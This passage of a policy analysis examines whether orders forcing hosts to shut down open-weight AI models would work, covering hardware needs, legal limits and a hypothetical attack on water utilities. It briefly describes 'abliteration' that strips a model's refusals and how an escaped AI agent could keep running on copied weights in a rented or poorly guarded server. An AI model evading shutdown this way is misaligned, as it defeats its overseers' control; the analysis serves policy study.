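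The leading open models are far larger. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, gives 975 billion parameters for Thinking Machines' Inkling and 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. The last column of this table shows how many 80-gigabyte data-centre chips would hold the weights at 4 bits:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips needed |
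|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1, or a gaming card |
| The invented publisher's model | 250 billion | 500 GB | 125 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | 5 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1,950 GB | 488 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A server with eight such chips has 640 gigabytes, which is enough for a model of about a trillion parameters at 4 bits. Kimi K3 would need three of those servers.

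People can compress a model further, though its answers usually get worse. On August 29, the day after Z.ai published the weights, KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) put the minimum for running the model at 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, whereas Z.ai's official version uses 8, so people evidently already had a heavily compressed version. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-GGUF* is one such version, with instructions for running it on a personal machine.

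An owner who is willing to wait can also run GLM-5.3 without data-centre chips. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 40 billion. The computer must still hold all 744 billion in memory, but at 4 bits per parameter it reads only about 20 gigabytes per token. A workstation with 400 gigabytes of ordinary memory that delivers 100 gigabytes per second could therefore produce at most five tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take more than three minutes, and an agent task that required writing 500,000 tokens would take about 28 hours.

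An enthusiast with an expensive workstation could keep a leading open model running slowly for personal use, but most individuals would have to settle for a smaller model. A university, a mid-sized company or a criminal gang could run the leading model at full speed on its own server or a rented one. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight chips would cost $576 a day. An order that bound hosts but not compute providers would still allow these rentals, even inside the United States.

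### How far smaller and open models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of a model's abilities. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to May 2026 and lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

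Models that run on consumer hardware are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to do well on particular tests. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the leading models have become much more capable since then.

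These lags limit how long a shutdown order could keep an ability out of reach. If the publisher's model is dangerous because it is among the most capable open models, a different model with the same ability might run on a gaming graphics card within about a year. Officials could also order American hosts not to serve that model, but people could run it on their own computers without a host.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes how the company first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities.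 Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the head start was about four months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted release works. The example also concerns a closed model that the public never had, so it shows what defenders can do with a few months but not whether a shutdown order would give them that long. An order against a published model would slow some attackers, but those who already had copies would carry on.

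### DeepSeek after the app bans

No government is widely known to have ordered hosts to stop serving an open-weight model, but some have restricted an app built on one. In 2025, South Korea temporarily removed the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot from the country's app stores. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, the government acted because of allegations that DeepSeek had sent users' data to China without their consent.

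The removal made the app harder to get, but anyone could still download the weights, and other companies could offer the model on their own machines, as Google Cloud now does. Straight Arrow News also reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run some of their products on Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less than American alternatives.

This was a reasonable outcome for a privacy rule. A Korean company running DeepSeek's weights on a server in Seoul wouldn't be sending its customers' data to China, so officials didn't need to stop it. But if they had been worried about what the model could do, the same measure would have achieved very little.

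The restriction's effect on use is hard to measure. A fall in app downloads would not show how many people stopped using DeepSeek and how many reached the same model through another company. There seems to be no public count of those who switched.

### The GLM-5.3 removal

Hugging Face's removal of a modified GLM-5.3 in October 2026 is a closer test because it involved weights. Z.ai had announced the original model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was better at finding security flaws than the company had expected.

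Users soon produced "abliterated" versions. Abliteration finds and disables the small part of a model that makes it refuse requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In early October, Hugging Face took down one abliterated version whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations.

A month later, another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still on the site. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity". In July, before GLM-5.3 came out, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards.

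Qazinform, citing the publication Hive Security, reports that Hugging Face removed the model for breaking its content policy. The policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. But Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and not others like it. It may have objected mainly to the model's advertised purpose. If so, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

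Z.ai's original model was evidently still available too, since one of the bloggers was recommending it in November. Attackers may not need an abliterated version, because simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's tests.

People could also use a modified GLM-5.3 without downloading anything, because a company called Abliteration.ai sells access to one through a website and API. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company wants to help defenders imitate attackers, but that it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), a blog post by the German IT company Fame Systems, says that customers can't download the modified weights. An order to this host would therefore stop that version for everyone, at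 least until somebody made another like it.

Nobody appears to have published figures on use before and after Hugging Face's removal. The effect was probably small because so many substitutes remained. But Hugging Face chose to remove one file and left similar ones available, so its removal is weak evidence of what would happen if every host and repository in a country had to act together.

Z.ai has kept some control over hosts by contract. IlSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if they earn more than a set amount. Small hosts are exempt, and people who ignore licences can avoid the review in practice.

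### When a partial shutdown helps

A mandate that leaves copies running can be seen as a failure, or as a way to gain time and limit harm by cutting off cheap, large-scale access. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a point similar to the second view when he spoke to Stokel-Walker about repositories: determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that is different from giving everyone a model without any.

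A partial shutdown fails against incidents in which one use of the model is enough to cause the harm. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in a test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 completed one serious cyberattack task in eight hours of work, for about $20. An attacker could do that on a private machine, even a slow one, and then use the result against every computer with the same flaw. A pathogen design would also need to be produced only once. An American order would barely affect a foreign government with its own data centres, whatever it wanted the model for.

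The case for a partial shutdown is much stronger when the attacker needs the model again for each victim. Suppose a gang uses GLM-5.3 to cheat 10,000 people out of their savings through persuasive conversations of 20,000 tokens each. The slow workstation from earlier would need about 463 days to produce those 200 million tokens, which would give banks and police more than a year to respond.

A rented eight-chip server might produce 2,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous conversations, enough to finish a 200-million-token job in about 28 hours. The shutdown order would then stop amateurs but not an organised gang, unless compute providers also checked their largest customers or investigators found the server. The gang might also manage with a weaker model on a few gaming cards, since fraud doesn't necessarily require a leading model. A partial shutdown therefore works best against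 people who can't easily get the hardware and whose misuse needs both a very capable model and a lot of computing.

A shutdown mandate that covers hosts should also work well against accidents. If the publisher's model had a fault that made it delete customers' files, hosts would switch off the shared copies, and a public warning would be enough to make most companies running it privately stop. A few owners might miss the warning, but nobody would move to a foreign host to keep running a model that deletes files.

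Whether an escaped agent keeps running after hosts comply depends on where its model runs. If it relies on a model run by an American host, it stops when the host cuts off access, unless it can open an account elsewhere. If it has copied the weights, it needs enough memory to run them, which for GLM-5.3 at 4 bits is at least 372 gigabytes. It couldn't run them unnoticed on an ordinary laptop, but it might be able to on a rented server or in a poorly guarded data centre, where an order to hosts would not reach it.

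## Burdens, legal limits and possible rules for hosts

A host that must be able to stop a model at any hour needs someone available around the clock. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $1 million. That would be about 17% of the hypothetical small host's $6 million revenue, but 0.5% of the hypothetical inference provider's $200 million.

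Most hosts presumably already have an engineer on call for outages, and having that engineer handle shutdowns too would cost far less. A host would need the more expensive arrangement only if the law required shutdown within minutes.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says that shutdown functions are costly to build and that existing technology doesn't necessarily have them. She thinks the burden of the House bill falls mainly on developers and the first companies to build systems on their models. Hosts should find it easier to start building shutdown functions, because they already load and unload models every day.

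Storing records is cheap. SVDaily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026) reports a claim by Baseten, a large inference provider, that it handles more than a billion requests a day. If each request and its answer came to 8 kilobytes of text, a month's records would fill about 240 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $4,800 a month. The larger costs are protecting confidential records from theft and losing customers who chose the host because it kept no records.

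Customers may also sue over a shutdown. American contract law usually excuses a company from a promise that a government order makes impossible to keep, but this excuse doesn't cover a host that acts early on its own suspicion. The House bill doesn't protect companies from lawsuits for stopping a model in good faith. Congress could add some protection, as American copyright law does for websites that remove material.

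Fine-tuned models make liability harder to assign. Bhargava points out that a court would have to look at the model, the data and how each company managed them before deciding what caused a harm. She advises companies to divide the responsibility by contract.

### Fines and the size of real hosts

Real inference providers are much bigger than the hypothetical small host. Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures said in Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* that many were growing at multiples of a "$100 million-plus baseline" in the first half of 2026. *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (Deutscher, 2026) covers one of several large funding rounds. In December, investors valued Baseten at up to $30 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Inference Startup Baseten Raises $3 Billion* (2026). Baseten claims its annualised revenue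 has tripled since June but won't disclose the figure.

The House bill's ordinary maximum fine of $2 million a day would hit companies of these sizes very differently:

| Company | Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Days of revenue lost to one day's fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small host | $6 million | $16,400 | 122 |
| Inference start-up at Das's baseline | $100 million | $274,000 | 7.3 |
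| Invented inference provider | $200 million | $548,000 | 3.7 |
| Smallest company the bill covers | $500 million | $1.37 million | 1.5 |

The bill would not currently fine the first three, because they earn too little. If the Secretary of Homeland Security lowered the revenue threshold to include them, the maximum fines would stay the same, because the statute sets them. A rule for smaller hosts would need a cap tied to revenue. For example, a cap of 1% of annual revenue per day would limit the small host's fines to $60,000 a day.

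A host that leases its chips would also have to keep paying for them during a shutdown. Newcomer reports that Baseten, Fireworks AI and Modal lease all their computing capacity, and that some investors worry about the margins of such companies. Suppose the inference provider runs the publisher's open-weight model on 320 chips leased at $3 an hour each. The lease would cost $23,040 a day whether or not the model was running, though the provider could recover some of that by loading another model.

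### Hospitals and utilities

Baseten (2026) lists among its customers Abridge, which writes up doctors' conversations with patients, and OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' medical questions. A shutdown at one host could therefore disrupt work in many hospitals that have never heard of the host.

The harm from a shutdown depends on what people can do without the model. A doctor can write notes by hand for a week. But a hospital that uses the medical software company's program to help read 400 X-rays a day would have to read 2,800 without it that week, and some patients would wait longer if the hospital had cut its night staff because of the program. A utility that used a model to sort reports of broken power lines would have the same problem in a storm.

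TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends that companies keep a second model ready. That is fairly easy for a chatbot, but a model fine-tuned on medical scans needs a replacement tested on the same kind of scans. If the replacement comes from the same base model, one shutdown order could stop both.

CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the sudden June order against Anthropic's models hurt the people using them to defend against cyberattacks.

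Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but not when issuing an order. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which isn't the same as weighing the harm from the shutdown itself. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to check who depends on the model before ordering a shutdown, with an exception for the first few hours of an emergency.

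### Free speech

Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech since about 2000. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The Supreme Court has not decided whether code is speech, and a running model is not quite the same as code or weights.

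The law is also unsettled on whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are, and criticises an early ruling that doubted it. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* adds that most current proposals regulate AI based on its content. Courts usually strike down such laws unless the government has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. The group's examples, bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, are less like a shutdown duty than the word "most" suggests.

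A developer might argue that it expresses itself through the model's design. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases this argument on a Supreme Court case about a wedding website designer, reasoning that Anthropic writes down values and trains its models to follow them. An inference provider that only runs someone else's weights would find this argument harder to use. Lawyers disagree even about whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights. Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, calls the Lawfare article of that title "poppycock".

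Orders to cut off access could also infringe users' rights. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, describes an April hearing over an order cutting off one ChatGPT user. OpenAI cited a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law keeping sex offenders off social media, and suggested that the order might violate the user's right to obtain information. As far as the blog's author knew, the court didn't discuss the point.

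The government has a good answer to most of these objections. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that was being used for prostitution, and held that selling books didn't give the shop First Amendment protection from closure. By the same reasoning, officials could stop a model that was hacking into banks even if it also wrote essays, though they would have a much weaker case if they stopped it because of the essays.

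One clause of the House bill comes close to that limit. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as likely to break the service's terms, and an emergency order could require them to suspend it. Hosts' terms often forbid lawful material, such as sexual fiction. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting these suspensions to illegal acts and the incidents listed in the bill.

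Officials might also use a lawful power to punish a company for its views. Anthropic has made a free-speech claim in its dispute with the Defense Department, with mixed early results. According to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, a district judge ruled for the company in March, but in April an appeals court denied it emergency relief in a parallel case under another statute.

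Requiring companies to keep or disclose records also raises a question about forced speech. LawAI reports that in March a judge refused to block a California law on disclosing AI training data, but thought that xAI, which is challenging the law, might still win. Requiring a confidential report to a regulator should be easier to defend than requiring a public statement, and the House bill would exempt companies' reports from public-records requests.

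### Orders before hearings

Constitutional due process normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in a 1908 case about Chicago's seizure of chicken that the city believed had gone bad. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors order a dangerous mine to stop work at once. The mine's owner could then ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The House bill allows the same amount of time for reconsidering a shutdown.

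A host named in an order would therefore probably lose if it argued that it should have had a hearing first. A medical software company whose model was shut down along with everyone else's has a stronger complaint, because the bill gives it no way to ask for reconsideration. Congress could let anyone who lost service ask for an exemption, and require the government to present new evidence to extend an order beyond a week.

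The June order had fewer safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department didn't have to invite public comment before sending its letter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export-control authority the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. That description is fair, because the export statute exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

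But that power may not extend to hosts of open-weight models. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A host could argue that this exemption covers a model anyone can download. No court seems to have decided whether it does.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The government clearly has to pay if it seizes a host's servers for its own use. When it only restricts how an owner may use property, courts usually weigh the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the reason for the restriction. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a ban of nearly three years on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a host that had to take one model offline for a week would probably receive no compensation.

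Congress could compensate hosts anyway. The small host earns about $115,000 a week, so paying it for a mistaken order would cost the government little. Compensation would also give officials a reason to check their evidence. The payments should exclude any host that ignored clear warnings about a customer, or careless companies could profit from an incident.

### Federal and state orders

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, but a president can't cancel state laws by executive order alone. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), there is still no comprehensive federal AI law, and legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July.

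The House bill wouldn't settle whether a state's order or the Secretary's prevails. It overrides state law only on access to the confidential information that companies submit, and doesn't address state shutdown powers. If California ordered a host to stop a model and the Secretary ordered the host only to slow it down, the host could obey both by stopping it. The orders would conflict only if the Secretary required the model to keep running, perhaps because a power grid depended on it.

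Other proposals would divide the power differently. In March Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws but let states set stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). It would also make companies that substantially modify an AI product, which could include fine-tuners, liable as developers. Anthropic's proposal would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

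States can often regulate products made elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the farms were in other states. California could probably tell a host to stop serving a model to Californians. An order to switch the model off in Ohio too would be much easier to challenge.

Fines could also add up under overlapping laws. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill covering developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. A large developer that violated both that law and the federal one through a single failure could owe $5 million a day. Few hosts would meet New York's spending threshold unless they also trained models.

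### What other intermediaries already have to do

Lawmakers have often placed duties on companies that store or carry something they didn't make. Three such laws and one rule are in force, and the Commerce Department proposed another rule in 2024:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. copyright takedown (1998) | A notice from the copyright owner | "Expeditiously" | Loss of protection from damages of up to $150,000 per work |
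| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | A request from a person shown in an intimate image published without consent | 48 hours | Fines of more than $50,000 per violation |
| EU terrorist content rules (2021) | A removal order from a national authority | One hour | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failures |
| U.S. cloud identification proposal (2024) | A foreign customer opens an account, or trains a model that could help with cyberattacks | Identification for the account; a report within 15 days for the training | Civil fines, and prison for deliberate violations |
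| U.S. export rule on data centres (2026) | Supplying a lot of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country | A licence in advance, or within 90 days for existing services | Export-control fines and possible loss of future supplies |

The best evidence on mistaken takedown requests comes from copyright. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million requests in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). About one in 25 requests targeted material that plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own, and more than a quarter raised some question about the request's validity. A website may have to pay damages if it ignores a valid notice but usually loses little by removing lawful material, so it has a reason to remove whatever anybody complains about. A small host would face the same incentive if a competitor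 could report its customers' models.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of an image, which hashes make practical. The Act has no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest its removal. Platforms have had to comply only since May 2026, so it is too early to know how often they remove images they shouldn't.

The EU's one-hour rule is the closest precedent for an emergency order. A national authority has to give the exact address of the material, and the host must have a contact point that can receive orders. A host normally gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure before its first order, and the law excuses a failure to comply that wasn't the host's fault. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders from six countries by the end of 2023 and reported that hosts generally acted quickly. But finding every derivative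 of a model is much harder than removing a web page, and shutting down a model by mistake could disable software that a hospital uses.

The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain training runs. Someone who only ran a finished model they had downloaded would have had to show identification, but the cloud company would not have had to report the activity. The proposal doesn't appear to have taken effect, so there is no compliance record. In 2025 the Commerce Department instead listed warning signs for suppliers, such as a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)).

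The export rule of November 2026 goes further. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that it requires a licence when somebody supplies advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to give a restricted company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

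1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That agrees with the figure of about 750 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The hypothetical inference provider needs eight chips for each copy of the publisher's model, so 750 chips could run about 93 copies. A gang with one rented server would be far below the threshold.

The rule also applies when a data centre's customer trains or provides models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An inference provider renting chips in Frankfurt could therefore bring the data centre under the rule by selling enough model access to a Chinese firm. Suppliers have to ask who owns their customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing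 Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Even indirect ownership matters, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so nobody can yet measure compliance. The rule may be challenged in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as apparently expanding the department's authority over remote access, which was already in doubt after the June order. Congress could avoid similar doubt about shutdown orders by giving officials explicit authority over hosts.

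### An attack through three hosts

Suppose a gang fine-tunes the publisher's open-weight model to break into water utilities. It runs the result as an adapter on the small host, which serves 299 other customers from the same base model. It also merges the adapter into a full copy of the model and uploads it to the inference provider under a harmless name. It runs another copy on eight chips rented from the cloud platform.

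The gang attacks 20 utilities an hour: 12 through the small host, five through the inference provider and three from the rented chips. Investigators trace the attacks to all three services at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and email each service.

Without any legal duty, the inference provider acts after 12 hours. The cloud platform takes 30 hours because its lawyers want more evidence. Nobody at the small host reads the email until 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 hours after it arrived. The number of utilities attacked in the meantime is:

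(12 × 55) + (5 × 12) + (3 × 30) = 810

The times and shares are invented, and the gang doesn't move its work when it loses a service. A real gang would probably try to, so these totals are best used to compare designs.

**A capability duty above a size threshold** would change nothing at the House bill's $500 million, because the inference provider is too small and the cloud platform's duty covers models it serves, not chips a customer rents. If Congress lowered the threshold to $50 million, the inference provider would have tested controls and staff on call, and could stop the merged model within an hour. The total would fall to 755. A company that has practised is also less likely to switch off the wrong model. The duty is expensive for each company it covers, but it covers few, and it doesn't specify when a host should act.

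**A duty limited to obeying orders that name a model** could apply to every host, because a host that never received an order would have little to do beyond keeping a contact who answers at weekends. If officials took 12 hours to confirm the facts and the small host took another four because it had never done this before, the host would stop the adapter at hour 16 and the total would fall to 342.

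The main danger is that an order names the publisher's model instead of the gang's adapter and cuts off the small host's other 299 customers. An order should therefore identify the account, file or adapter wherever officials know it, as an EU removal order gives an exact web address. The rented chips would keep running, since the cloud platform can't search them for a model by name.

**Identification and records for compute providers.** The cloud platform would know who had rented the eight chips and have a procedure for urgent reports, so it might cut the gang off in two hours. That would reduce the total to 726. The name on the account might also help the police, unless it was false. Every customer would have to give up some privacy, and checking them all would cost much more than checking only the largest.

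Compute providers could also stop most hosts, because many inference providers own no chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it. If the small host's compute provider switched off all the host's servers after two hours, the gang would attack only 90 utilities, the fewest under any of these designs, but 299 other customers would lose service. This method is harder to use against a large host. SVDaily reports that Baseten runs on 18 clouds, so officials might have to contact 18 companies.

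**Contractual duties from the developer.** The publisher's licence could require large hosts to stop running a derivative when the publisher asks. If the publisher confirmed the evidence and told the inference provider within four hours, the total would fall to 770. Contracts worked quickly in June, when Amazon posted its notice about Fable 5 about four hours after Anthropic received the government's order. According to TechTarget, some customers already ask AI vendors for similar clauses.

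A contract that lets a model's publisher make hosts shut down their versions costs the government almost nothing, but the government can't enforce it, and criminals can ignore it. The publisher might not know that a small host exists. The publisher could also abuse the clause to shut down a competitor's version, so the contract would need to specify what evidence the publisher must give.

The ranking depends heavily on where the gang does most of its work. If it carried out 12 attacks an hour from the rented chips and only three through the small host, identification would do much better:

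| Rule | Utilities attacked, mostly through the small host | Utilities attacked, mostly from rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 810 | 585 |
| Capability duty above $50 million | 755 | 530 |
| Duty to obey orders | 342 | 468 |
| Identification by compute providers | 726 | 249 |
| Contractual duties | 770 | 545 |
| Orders and identification together | 258 | 132 |

Orders and identification work well together because they cover different services. Adding the capability duty would spare another 55 utilities in either case, and a company the size of the inference provider could afford it. The small host doesn't need the same controls. If someone there had answered the phone on Saturday and removed the adapter within two hours, the total would have fallen from 258 to 90, and the other 299 customers would have kept their service.
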